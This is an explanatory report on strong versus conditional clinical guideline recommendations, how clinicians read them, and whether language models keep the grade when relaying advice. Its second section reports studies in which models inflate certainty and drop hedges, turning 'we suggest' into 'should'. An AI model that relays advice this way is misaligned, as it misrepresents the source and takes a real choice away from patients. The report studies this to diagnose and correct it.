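# Strong and conditional recommendations: whether language models preserve the difference

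## What the strength of a recommendation means

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations to help clinicians and patients choose care in a particular situation. An expert panel writes it after a systematic review of the research, and usually grades each recommendation by its strength, or how firmly it advises the action. A recommendation is strong if nearly all informed patients in that situation would want to follow it, and conditional (many guidelines say "weak") if most would but many would not.

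Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can summarise a guideline, simplify it for a patient or answer a question from it. In each case, the model is passing on someone else's advice and can drop or alter the grade, which indicates how strong a recommendation is. One such error is flattening, in which a conditional recommendation reads like a strong one and a patient who had a real choice never hears of it. To recognise flattening, readers need to know how guideline panels decide on a grade and which words they use to express it.

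### How a panel reaches a grade

Much of the vocabulary comes from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 50 organisations had endorsed the system by 2012, according to *Using GRADE methodology for the development of public health guidelines* (Akl, Kennedy and colleagues, 2012). In the process that *GRADE guidelines 1* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) describes, a panel frames a question, chooses the outcomes of interest and rates their importance, evaluates the evidence, and then combines that evidence with the values of patients and society to arrive at a recommendation.

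Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be in the estimated effects, rated as high, moderate, low or very low. Strength of recommendation is how confident the panel is that the benefits of an action outweigh its harms for the people covered. *GRADE guidelines 14* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) treats strength as a continuum, which GRADE divides for simplicity into four categories: strong for, weak for, weak against and strong against.

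Four factors determine whether a recommendation is strong or conditional, and *GRADE guidelines 15* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) gives examples of each. One is the balance of benefits and harms. After a heart attack, low-dose aspirin reduces deaths and further attacks with few side effects. The benefits far outweigh the harms, so a strong recommendation is very likely. In people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and only a moderate risk of stroke, an anticoagulant prevents some strokes but causes more bleeding. The benefits and harms are closely balanced, which favours a conditional recommendation.

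Certainty of evidence is another factor, and hormone therapy after the menopause shows what can happen when it is neglected. In the 1990s, observational studies, which do not assign people to treatments, linked the therapy to much less heart disease. This evidence was of low certainty, as was the evidence linking the therapy to breast cancer. Guideline panels gave advice that they presented as strong, or that doctors at least took as strong, and many doctors encouraged their patients to start the therapy. Randomised trials later refuted the heart benefit, at least for women well past the menopause, while the cancer risk turned out to be real. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues argue that the evidence had only ever justified a weak recommendation.

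The panel has to judge both what typical patients care about and how much patients differ. One panel on blood-clot prevention assumed that typical patients would value preventing one stroke as much as avoiding three serious gastrointestinal bleeds. By that measure, preventing 10 strokes is worth as much as avoiding 30 bleeds, so a drug that prevents 10 strokes does more good than harm if it causes 20 bleeds, but more harm than good if it causes 40. Patients can differ widely. When researchers asked people at risk of atrial fibrillation what risk of a serious bleed they would accept to lower their chance of a stroke by 8%, most would accept a 22% risk, but a few would accept only a small one.

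Different values can even lead panels to opposite recommendations. Two panels within one guideline programme used the same trial comparing aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes, while the peripheral vascular disease panel recommended aspirin because it cared more about avoiding large costs for small gains. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues consider both recommendations appropriate because each panel stated its values alongside its recommendation.

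Resources are the remaining factor. A year's supply of an expensive drug may cost as much as one nurse's salary in the United States and as much as 20 nurses' salaries in China, so panels in the two countries could reasonably make different recommendations. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025), a recent restatement of the method, gives cost less weight than before, treating it as a secondary consideration that matters mostly for decisions about whole populations. No formula combines the factors, so panels have to use judgement, and panels that agree on the evidence can still disagree on the grade.

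### Strength and certainty can come apart

As a rule, strong recommendations rest on evidence of high or moderate certainty. Guyatt and colleagues allow a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence only in special circumstances, the clearest of which is an emergency. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a bleed in the brain. Only low-certainty evidence supports giving vitamin K or plasma to limit the bleeding. But the patient may die, and nearly anyone would want the treatment, so a panel can recommend it strongly while admitting that little is known about how well it works. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues list five such situations. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later research proved the recommendation wrong.

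Strong recommendations based on weak evidence are not rare. In the World Health Organization guideline on HIV prevention that Akl and colleagues describe, 12 of the 15 graded recommendations rested on low or very low certainty evidence, but only 10 were conditional, so at least two of the strong recommendations had weak evidence.

Other guideline bodies also rate strength separately from evidence. NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, says in its manual chapter *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline* that strength is "conceptually different" from the quality of the evidence. Cardiology panels assign a class for strength and a level for evidence, and the American Heart Association's *Applying Class of Recommendations and Level of Evidence* (2019) allows any class with any level.

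The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which advises on screening and other preventive care for people without symptoms, grades its recommendations with a single letter. Its procedure manual determines the letter from a grid of certainty against size of net benefit. High certainty of a substantial benefit earns an A, moderate certainty of the same benefit earns a B, and a small benefit earns a C at either level of certainty. When certainty is low, the Task Force gives no grade, however large the benefit looks. Because the letter combines certainty and benefit, readers cannot separate the two ratings as they would with GRADE.

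### What follows for patients, clinicians and policy makers

For a patient, the strength of a recommendation predicts what informed people like them would choose. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues illustrate a strong recommendation with folate supplements before and during pregnancy, which are cheap, have no proven adverse effects and prevent serious defects of the baby's spine and brain. They expect every informed woman to take the supplements. Their example of a conditional recommendation is chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer. Most women would accept it, but an appreciable number would decide that a small possible gain in survival does not justify the side effects.

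The grade of a recommendation determines how a clinician should use the consultation. After a strong recommendation, the discussion can be short, and the clinician can focus on helping the patient carry the treatment through. A conditional recommendation calls for shared decision making, in which clinician and patient work out together which option fits what the patient cares about. A decision aid, a tool that lays out the options and their likely results, can help with this. A doctor who presents conditional advice as settled skips this shared decision making.

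Policy makers can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations and use adherence to it as a measure of good care. With a conditional recommendation, differences between doctors or regions may be appropriate, and the only fair measure is whether patients got the information and help they needed to decide. A recommendation's strength is separate from its urgency. For example, a British hip fracture panel gave low priority to a recommendation on surgical nails because most surgeons already used them. Grades can also affect what patients pay, since the USPSTF's grades determine which services most American insurers must cover without charge, as AcademyHealth (2026) notes in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*.

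### The wording of each grade

Each body has its own set phrases. Those for the American Heart Association below date from May 2019.

| Body | Firm advice to act | Advice that leaves room | Advice against, or no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE panels | "We recommend" | "We suggest" | "We recommend" or "we suggest" not doing it |
| NICE | "Offer", "advise" | "Consider" | "Do not offer" |
| American Heart Association | Class 1: "is recommended", "should be performed" | Class 2a: "is reasonable"; Class 2b: "may be considered" | Class 3: "is not recommended" (no benefit), "causes harm" (harm) |
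| USPSTF | A and B: "offer or provide" | C: offer "for selected patients" | D: "discourage"; I: insufficient evidence |

Guideline organizations use different words for the strength of a recommendation. NICE uses "consider" for a weak recommendation, but the *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tells American cardiology panels to avoid the word because it is vague. NICE uses "offer" for a strong recommendation, which the patient is still free to decline. NICE panels write "must" when there is a legal duty or when ignoring the advice would have serious consequences.

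Where a panel puts the grade also matters. *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* (Gregson, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) has "strong recommendation" or "conditional recommendation" in brackets after each sentence, so a paraphrase that blurs the verb can still keep the label. According to an earlier NICE manual, NICE decided against labels and symbols and expresses strength in the wording alone. Rewriting NICE's "consider" as "offer" therefore changes the grade and leaves no trace of the original.

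The USPSTF's C and I grades are easy to misread. A C means that the Task Force is at least moderately certain the benefit is small, and that the choice should depend on the patient. An I means that it cannot tell whether the service does more good than harm. The meaning of C has also changed. Under the definitions adopted after May 2007, the Task Force recommended "against routinely providing the service"; the current text recommends offering it selectively. One service can also have several grades. Bowel cancer screening gets a B from age 45 to 49, an A from 50 to 75 and a C after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*, so a summary that omits the ages can't show which grade applies to which patients.

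GRADE's developers offered alternatives to the word "weak" because it caused problems. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues report that panels worried readers would confuse a weak recommendation with weak evidence, feel free to ignore it, or think the panel was unsure of its own advice. The HIV guideline panel was concerned that policy makers might treat "weak" as an excuse to do nothing, so it wrote "conditional" and spelled out the conditions for each recommendation. "Conditional" also prompts readers to ask what the recommendation depends on, which is usually the patient's values, the resources available and the setting. Both terms refer to the same grade, and clinicians misread it under either name.

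### How binding and how certain

Obligation words such as "must", "should" and "may consider", which linguists call deontic terms, express how binding an action is. Hedges such as "may", "possible" and "suggests" express doubt about a claim. Obligation words belong in recommendations, while hedges belong in statements of fact, and guideline writers are supposed to know which of the two they are writing. Otto and colleagues tell their guideline writers that a recommendation must be "actionable, NOT a statement of fact".

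The certainty of a claim and the strength of a recommendation can vary independently. "Plasma may limit the bleeding, and doctors should give it" combines a tentative claim with a strong recommendation. "This tablet shortens a cold by half a day, and patients may consider it" combines a confident claim with a conditional recommendation.

The strength of a recommendation is easy to confuse with the certainty of the evidence because English uses some of the same words for both. "May" gives permission in "clinicians may consider the drug" but expresses doubt in "the drug may reduce pain". Similarly, "suggest" marks a conditional recommendation in "we suggest surgery" and a hedged finding in "the trials suggest a benefit". Even official phrase lists mix the two. For Class 2b recommendations, the American Heart Association's phrases include "may be considered", which is about obligation, and descriptions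 of a treatment's usefulness as "unknown" or "uncertain", which are about evidence. Counting the hedges in a guideline is therefore a poor way to measure how firmly it recommends something.

### One recommendation, four relays

*World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk Allergy* (Brozek, Firmino and colleagues, 2022) is a real example of a guideline. It deals with the immediate kind of milk allergy, in which symptoms usually begin within two hours of drinking milk and can be life-threatening. One treatment is oral immunotherapy. The patient swallows small daily doses of milk, which increase over some three to nine months to a maintenance dose that may continue indefinitely. Patients who succeed can have some milk and need a less strict diet. But the doses can set off allergic reactions, and the routine is demanding because patients can't take a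 dose when they are tired or ill, or within a few hours of sport.

The panel split its advice by what the patient values. It suggests the treatment for people who care more about being able to have milk, even a little, than about avoiding reactions during therapy. It suggests against it for people with the opposite priority. Both halves are conditional, and both rest on moderate-certainty evidence. Here are four ways to relay them:

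- Faithful: "The panel suggests oral immunotherapy if being able to have some milk matters more to you than avoiding allergic reactions during treatment. If avoiding reactions matters more, it suggests not having it. Both are conditional recommendations: most informed people would follow them but many would not, so talk it over with your doctor. The evidence is of moderate certainty."
- Flattened: "People with this allergy should have oral immunotherapy. The evidence is of moderate certainty."
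- Over-hedged: "The panel conditionally suggests oral immunotherapy if having some milk matters more to you than avoiding reactions, and conditionally suggests not having it if the reverse is true. However, it is very unclear whether the treatment might possibly help anyone."
- Grade left out: "The panel favours oral immunotherapy for people who care more about having some milk than about avoiding reactions, and opposes it for people with the opposite priority. The evidence is of moderate certainty."

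The flattened version turns a suggestion into a "should" and omits the patients for whom the panel advised against treatment, though it describes the evidence correctly. The over-hedged version preserves the strength of the recommendation but misstates the certainty of the evidence. The version without a grade gives the correct direction and values, but a reader cannot tell whether nearly everyone with those values would agree or only most.

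Human authors also make this mistake. The same guideline recommends against immunotherapy through a skin patch outside research, and its summary table marks the recommendation as strong, based on very low certainty evidence. In the paper's abstract, Brozek and colleagues write that the panel "suggests" this and describe the recommendations as conditional because certainty is low. A model that worked from the abstract alone would report the strong recommendation as conditional, even though it represented its source accurately.

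The four relays also show why certainty and obligation need separate tests. A test that compares only how certain each text sounds would mark down the over-hedged version but pass the flattened one, which doesn't overstate the evidence. The flattened version's error is in the word "should", and only a test of how strongly each text tells the reader to act would find it.

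## Four views of what models do to graded advice

Language models can make a conditional recommendation sound like an order, and three of the four views try to explain why. The first is that models tend to make whatever they rewrite sound firmer. The second is that the words for the grades may never have meant the same thing to all readers. The third is that models can tell strong from conditional advice but lose the difference when the task rewards brevity or plain language. The fourth view is a warning about the remedy, since advice with too many hedges also fails readers.

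A person could hold all four views, but each points to a different remedy. Most of the evidence is about how certain a claim sounds, so some of the arguments need an extra step before they apply to how firmly a panel recommends an action.

### Models add firmness

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) study certainty distortion, a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite that should have kept its meaning. They call a rise in certainty inflation and a fall deflation. In one of their examples, a radiology report gives chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and a model's paraphrase gives it as the explanation. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating an undiagnosed disease.

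The case against the models is that they change certainty mostly in one direction. Random changes would make texts less certain about as often as more certain, but most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. The researchers also considered three other explanations. Models normally choose each word partly by chance, but distortion rose when the researchers made them always choose the most likely word. Shorter texts have less room for hedges, but differences in length did not fully account for the inflation. A sample full of tentative sentences would show mostly inflation because those sentences have more room to gain certainty, but for most models the imbalance remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of tentative and confident sentences.

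When models repeatedly paraphrased their own paraphrases of medical sentences, inflation kept increasing while deflation stayed roughly level. Medical advice often passes through several versions, from guideline to summary to leaflet to chatbot, so a little inflation at each step could add up.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, reach a similar conclusion about hospital notes. They call the distortion "systematic rather than random". The models usually erred by deleting the hedge, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". They suggest that models may have learned this from training text in which people had already removed hedges for simplicity.

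The tendency behind this view is common but not universal. In Belem and colleagues' tests, two of the five main models were roughly balanced on scientific text, and one of those two deflated medical text more often than it inflated it. A larger limitation is that these findings concern certainty, while recommendations express obligation. Applying the findings to guidelines assumes that a model that turns "may" into "is" will also turn "we suggest" into "you should". That is plausible, since English uses "may" and "suggest" to express both certainty and obligation. But a model could make every statement of fact in a guideline more certain and still leave each recommendation as the panel wrote it.

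### The grades never had a fixed meaning

A model that copies "we suggest" exactly passes on the panel's advice only if the reader understands the phrase as the panel meant it. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, surveyed doctors and medical students in German-speaking countries and found that their responses were similar for strong recommendations but varied widely for weak ones. The researchers doubt that "linguistic means alone" will lead doctors to treat the right patients.

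The disagreements among guideline bodies over "weak" and "consider" support the same view. Griebenow and colleagues add that there is still no accepted wording for either strength of evidence or strength of recommendation, and that nobody has validated the current proposals.

Readers can also miss differences between words for certainty. A group of heart journal editors proposed "associated with" for results from studies that did not randomly assign patients to treatments. Only about half of the survey's respondents read the phrase as weaker than "causes", while a large majority read "could" as weaker. Some wordings therefore convey uncertainty much better than others, and Griebenow and colleagues want guideline writers to test wordings on readers before adopting them.

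If this view is right, a test that checks only whether a model kept the panel's words would pass answers that readers misunderstand. A better answer would also explain the grade in plain words, but a strict test of fidelity might mark it down for changing the panel's text.

However, some of the disagreement among doctors may be harmless. Two doctors who would treat different shares of their patients after a conditional recommendation may both have understood it. Showing that the grade has no stable meaning requires evidence that readers interpret it differently, beyond differences in what they would do. Respondents in the survey would also treat far more patients after a strong recommendation than after a weak one, so even imprecise grades carry information that a model can lose.

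### Models know the difference but do not keep it

This view combines two papers, neither of which argues for all of it. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, had a model rate the strength of recommendations from the American Heart Association. On average, its ratings were highest for the strong classes and lowest for Class 2b, the weakest advice in favour of a treatment. They conclude that the model's scoring "mirrors the clinical semantics" of strong and weak. Their study has the advantage of measuring recommendation strength directly.

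Du and colleagues supply the other half of the argument. When they asked a model directly how certain a phrase was, it did moderately well, though it confused neighbouring levels such as "probable" and "possible". The same model often dropped expressions of uncertainty when it summarised or rewrote a clinical note. They infer that the model can recognise uncertainty but prioritises compression and fluency. Models also kept less of the original uncertainty when they rewrote notes for patients than when they summarised them for other clinicians, who expect hedged language.

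Together, the two papers suggest that models pick up the grade of a recommendation but leave it out of the answer. If so, whoever sets the task is partly responsible. Asking for two short sentences in plain English pushes the model to cut words, and the phrase that marks the grade looks expendable because the advice still makes sense without it. The remedy would be to tell the model that the grade is part of the content it should keep.

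Neither study tested whether models preserve a recommendation's grade when they relay it. Wang and Chen tested grades but did not ask the model to relay them. Du and colleagues did test relaying, but they used diagnoses, which contain no recommendation to grade. A model could also rate the heart association's recommendations well by recognising set phrases such as "is reasonable", and might then do worse with a guideline that uses different vocabulary.

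Belem and colleagues also provide evidence against the part of this view about brevity and plain language. The models they tested changed the certainty of many sentences when asked only to paraphrase, a task that rewards neither. Four of the five models also changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them, the opposite of what we would expect if this view were right.

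### Readers need a direction

Even when a panel makes a conditional recommendation, it favours one option. If a model adds so many qualifications that the patient can't tell which one, the patient can miss out on a treatment they would have wanted, even if the answer looks cautious.

This view draws on the definition of a conditional recommendation and on what developers publish about hedging, not on any single author, and the research already mentioned gives it some support. Belem and colleagues acknowledge that deflation may obscure well-supported conclusions. In Griebenow and colleagues' survey, many respondents took a weak recommendation for a treatment as a reason only to consider it, so extra hedging would push some readers further in a direction they already lean.

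OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, states this view most clearly. It ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore improves a wrong answer but makes a right one worse. In one example, a model correctly recalls a long string of characters but begins with "If I remember correctly". OpenAI marks this answer as having "minor issues", while the same string without the hedge passes.

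OpenAI has also acted on complaints about hedging. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March 2026 update to one ChatGPT model reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The company was therefore trying to remove excess firmness as well as excess caution.

None of this justifies erasing the difference between strong and conditional recommendations. The answer "The panel suggests this treatment, though many people in your position would decline it" is both correct and confident, because it states plainly what the panel advised, including the room it left for choice. But a caveat about the model's own uncertainty can look like the word "conditional" in a guideline, so a developer who trains a model to drop such caveats may also teach it to drop "conditional".

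### What developers say they want

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, influence what the user does. Models should be more explicit as the uncertainty and the stakes increase. They should normally use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and avoid percentages. The causes of uncertainty OpenAI lists include gaps in knowledge, outdated information, unclear requests and unpredictable events. These are reasons for a model to doubt its own answer. A conditional grade is different, because a model can know exactly what the panel advised, including that the advice was conditional.

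The rule that comes closest to covering relayed advice appears under the heading "Avoid overstepping". When a user asks a model to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. A translation that turned "we suggest" into "you should" would clearly break this rule. It is less clear how far the rule applies to summaries, since a summary has to leave things out.

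Two other rules are partly relevant. One forbids models from misleading users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Leaving out a recommendation's grade could mislead them, but a model can present strong and conditional recommendations alike without intending to deceive. The other rule directs models to inform people about medical matters without giving definitive advice that should come from a professional. None of these rules mentions guidelines or grades of recommendation.

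OpenAI has since revised the document. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and on October 29, 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty requires models to be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, which again concerns the model's own uncertainty. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That comes closer to the purpose of a conditional recommendation, though it is a general aim and not a rule about relaying advice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

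In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The announcement describes "high standards of honesty" and a model that speaks frankly and treats users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Patients can't decide for themselves unless they know that the panel left them a choice. Anthropic may also give Claude extra instructions on specific topics, including medical advice. The announcement does not mention passing on another body's recommendations.

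Both companies present these documents as aims. OpenAI calls its Spec a target and does not claim that its models already meet it. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may not always match the constitution.

### Where the views part

The views differ first on whether doctors and patients share a rough understanding of "conditional". If they do, a model only needs to keep the word. Otherwise it also has to explain the grade, and studies that count preserved words overstate how much readers understand.

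They also disagree about how far the models are to blame. Journalists and press officers have long made tentative findings sound firm, and a model that did so no more than they do would be no worse than they are. Belem and colleagues found that human-written news stories changed certainty less often than the models' news versions did, but they caution that the comparison was not controlled. The journalists may have had extra information and were not instructed to preserve meaning.

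Which remedies are worth trying depends on whether models can tell the grades apart. Reminding a model to preserve the grade helps only if the model can recognise it. Otherwise, the model would need further training, or a guideline that labels each recommendation so plainly that it needs no interpretation.

It is also unclear whether the effect occurs in guidelines at all. Recommendations may be less prone to it than findings, since panels use set phrases and sometimes attach a strength label. But they may also be more prone to it, because "you should" is the natural way to give advice in plain English, and a writer simplifying "we suggest" will easily end up using it.

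The last disagreement is over whether anyone can correct the problem without creating the opposite one. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, inflation and deflation nearly balanced, yet many individual rewrites still changed how certain the text sounded. A model that made half of its conditional recommendations sound too certain and over-hedged the other half would show no bias on average, but every patient who used it would get the wrong impression of how strong the advice was.

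## How clinicians read strong and conditional recommendations

In surveys and trials, clinicians usually act on a strong recommendation when they are told that it is strong. They are much worse at working out the grade from a verb or a code, and they disagree widely about what to do after a conditional recommendation. Most of the researchers used the older label "weak" for conditional recommendations, which may have influenced the answers.

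### How binding the words sound

American researchers asked everyone who had registered for the 2008 conference of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal research body, how binding different obligation words sound. The 445 respondents read recommendations containing 12 such words and phrases. For each one, they moved a slider between 0 (no obligation) and 100 (full obligation) to show how much obligation they thought the guideline's authors had intended.

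"Must" had a median of 100, and the middle half of the answers spanned only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" a median of 33. The other nine terms, which included "should" and "is indicated", fell in between, with wide and overlapping ranges. Respondents could tell the extremes apart but agreed far less about the terms in the middle. Although respondents agreed most about "must", panels usually avoid it because it could imply a legal duty where none exists, as Griebenow and colleagues point out.

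More than half of these respondents had experience of developing guidelines, and only 30% provided health care. If people this familiar with guidelines disagree about what "should" means, practising clinicians are unlikely to agree more.

Weberschock, Dreher and colleagues (2016), in *Obligation of guideline recommendations*, asked 136 guideline developers in German-speaking countries to rate 13 terms from 0 to 100, then compared the ratings with those from an earlier survey of guideline users. The developers had worked on an average of about four guidelines each. They agreed that "must" and "must not" were highly binding but, like the users, varied in how they rated the usual words for strong and weak recommendations.

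The differences between the two groups were small, all under 10 points. Users found "soll" (shall), which marks a strong recommendation, 8.7 points less binding than developers did. They found "sollte nicht" (should not), which marks a weak recommendation against something, 6.6 points more binding.

German guidelines use "sollte" in weak recommendations. The natural English translation is "should", but "clinicians should" is one of GRADE's phrases for a strong recommendation. A model that translated word for word could therefore make a weak recommendation look strong to an English-speaking doctor.

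### What clinicians say they would do

In the second half of their online survey, Griebenow and colleagues asked how respondents would treat patients, which ratings of words do not show. Between September 2021 and March 2022, 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students completed the survey. The researchers presented GRADE's four grades in a fixed order, from a strong recommendation for treatment to a strong recommendation against it, without describing a patient, a drug or the size of any benefit. For each grade, respondents chose one of three responses. They then used a slider to show how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat, or said they could not give a number.

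| Recommendation | Would follow it for every patient | Would select patients | Would only consider treatment | Mean number treated out of 100 | Could not give a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for | 87.3% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 88.0 | 15.9% |
| Weak, for | 8.6% | 47.2% | 44.1% | 46.4 | 25.6% |
| Weak, against | 40.4% | 25.3% | 34.3% | 19.0 | 26.3% |
| Strong, against | 88.6% | 3.0% | 8.4% | 7.3 | 16.4% |

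Following a recommendation for every patient means treating everyone when it favours treatment and no one when it opposes treatment. By this measure, respondents clearly distinguished strong recommendations from weak ones. After a strong recommendation for a treatment, ten times as many respondents would treat everyone as after a weak one, and the mean number of patients treated was nearly twice as high.

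Given a weak recommendation for a treatment, most physicians would treat between 30 and 80 of 100 patients. Griebenow and colleagues point out that a patient who sought a second opinion could often get different advice based on the same recommendation.

A mean of 46.4 is also lower than GRADE's definition implies. If most informed patients would choose the treatment, a doctor who helped each of them decide would treat more than half. However, the three responses are a poor test of whether people knew the definition, because none of them meant "most patients, but not all". Respondents could choose to treat everyone, treat only "particularly promising cases" or only consider treatment.

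The share of respondents who could not give a number rose from 15.9% after the strong recommendation to 25.6% after the weak one. Griebenow and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that clinicians do not understand weak recommendations well. They considered whether some doctors see every decision as too individual to count, but rejected this as a full explanation because the share changed with the strength of the recommendation. That argument is not convincing, because the right number after a weak recommendation depends on what the patients want. A doctor who fully understood the grades would therefore have more reason to decline to answer after a weak recommendation than after a strong one.

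Physicians and students answered similarly, so clinical experience seems to do little to clarify what "weak" means. Physicians were somewhat more reserved, with 46.8% saying they would only consider a treatment after a weak recommendation for it, compared with 38.8% of students.

Extra phrases did not help much either. Respondents who said they would treat "selected patients" and those who would "only consider" treatment gave overlapping numbers, and even those who said they would treat "all" patients often gave numbers around 80. A model may therefore not clarify a conditional recommendation much by saying that it suits "selected patients", the phrase the USPSTF uses for its C grade. Griebenow and colleagues would prefer guidelines to describe the patients in whom the treatment is likely to work best.

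### Advice against a treatment

GRADE defines weak recommendations for and against a treatment as mirror images, but respondents did not treat them as such. After weak advice against a treatment, 40.4% would give it to no one, while only 8.6% would give a treatment to everyone after weak advice in favour. The slider responses were similarly unbalanced. After the weak advice against treatment, respondents withheld it from 81 patients in 100, compared with about 46 if they had followed both kinds of advice to the same extent.

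Physicians were more likely than students to treat no one (44.0% against 33.2%). Weberschock and colleagues found a related tendency among guideline developers, who rated two of five negative wordings as more binding than their positive counterparts. Neither survey establishes the reason. Doctors may feel that they need a justification to treat but not to withhold treatment, in which case even a conditional recommendation against a drug would be enough to stop them.

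Part of the 40.4% may come from the wording of the options. For negative advice, the middle option was to withhold treatment only in particularly high-risk cases, which means treating nearly everyone else. A doctor who wanted to withhold it from most patients and make a few exceptions had no suitable answer and may have chosen "none". The slider did not have this problem. Its mean of 19.0 fits GRADE's definition fairly well, since most patients would go without the treatment and a substantial minority would receive it. But that mean combines two groups, doctors who would make no exceptions and doctors who would treat up to half of their patients.

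The negative questions also confused some respondents. The researchers excluded 85 people who said they would treat no one and then set the slider at 100, apparently because they had read the slider backwards. Others may have made the same mistake in less obvious ways, so the means for negative advice are less reliable than those for positive advice.

Even so, the asymmetry affects how much harm flattening could do. If clinicians responded to a flattened recommendation as these respondents did to a strong one, they would treat about 42 more patients in every 100 when the advice favoured a treatment, and about 12 fewer when the advice was against it. The second effect is smaller because many doctors already read conditional advice against a treatment as close to a ban, but it still matters, since some of those 12 patients would have wanted the treatment.

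### Why residents missed strong recommendations

An earlier trial seems to contradict the survey. Akl, Guyatt and colleagues (2012), in *“Might” or “suggest”?*, randomly assigned medical residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to one of three pairs of wordings for strong and weak recommendations:

- "we recommend" and "we suggest"
- "clinicians should" and "clinicians might"
- "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend"

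In one study, 341 medical residents from Canada and the United States each read one strong and one weak recommendation. They chose what they would do in a hypothetical case, and the researchers judged whether the choice suited the strength of the recommendation. After a strong recommendation, most residents chose an action that suited a weak one. No pair of wordings for strong and weak recommendations was clearly better than the others, and the best one depended on the strength of the recommendation and whether it was for or against the treatment.

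In the German-language survey, by contrast, almost nine in ten respondents would follow a strong recommendation for every patient. The populations differed in language and training, but how the researchers asked the question probably explains much of the gap. Griebenow and colleagues presented each recommendation under its grade, so respondents knew its strength, whereas the residents had to infer it from the verb. Someone who has never learned GRADE's vocabulary reads "we recommend" as ordinary advice.

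The survey also made comparison easy, because respondents saw all four grades in order and could tell that the first was the firmest advice in favour. The residents saw only two recommendations, and in one of the three groups the two wordings differed by a single adverb.

The answer options also differed. "Treat all eligible patients" is a policy for a group, whereas a hypothetical case makes people think about an individual. A resident who discusses every decision with the patient might choose a cautious action even after recognising strong advice, and the researchers would have scored that as a mismatch. In *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals*, Santesso, Beauchemin and colleagues (2023) first asked about a single patient. After three rounds of interviews, they instead asked what the participant's institution should do, so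 that participants would focus on how the recommendation applied in general.

Nobody has tested both formats on the same people, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is correct, clinicians understand that a recommendation is strong when the guideline names the grade, but often miss it when the verb is the only clue. A model could then quote a panel's sentence exactly and still leave many readers unaware of how strong the advice is. The risk would be greatest with bodies such as NICE, which express strength through the verb alone.

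### Codes, labels and layout

Many guidelines also use a code to show the strength of each recommendation. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that readers can misinterpret strength however a panel expresses it, and advise panels to use both words and symbols. For panels that prefer numbers, they suggest "1" for strong and "2" for weak.

Few doctors seem to know what a grade such as "2B" means. Brandt, Vandvik and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayered and digitally structured presentation formats of trustworthy recommendations*, studied 181 physicians in Lebanon, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom, mostly during compulsory teaching sessions. They showed the physicians a recommendation labelled "2B" and asked what the number and the letter meant. Only 13% knew that "2" stood for a weak recommendation, while 42% knew that "B" stood for moderate-quality evidence. The recommendation began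 "We suggest", but that wording apparently did not help much. Yet 40% of the physicians agreed that they fully understood the difference between strong and weak recommendations. They may have understood the idea without knowing the code, but most of the physicians would learn very little from a model's answer that gave only "Grade 2B".

The main part of the study was a randomised comparison of two layouts. The standard layout came from UpToDate, a widely used clinical reference, and gave the recommendations as text with number and letter codes. The layered layout put the recommendation first, showed its strength in words and colour, and kept the supporting detail in boxes that readers could open. Each group of physicians saw screenshots of one layout, answered questions with handheld clickers, and wore blindfolds while the other group took its turn.

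Physicians who saw the layered layout understood the recommendation correctly more often than those who saw the standard one (72% vs. 58%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Nearly everyone in both groups chose an appropriate treatment, though prior knowledge of the condition may have helped them. After seeing both layouts, 72% preferred the layered one and 16% preferred the standard one. The researchers had helped develop the layered format and gave most of the lectures, which may have influenced these preferences.

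A simple explanation may have helped as much as the layout. After seeing one slide that defined strong and weak recommendations, 80% of the physicians who answered said they fully understood the difference, twice the share who had said so before. Brandt and colleagues did not test whether they did understand it, and the physicians had already shown that their confidence was a poor measure of their understanding.

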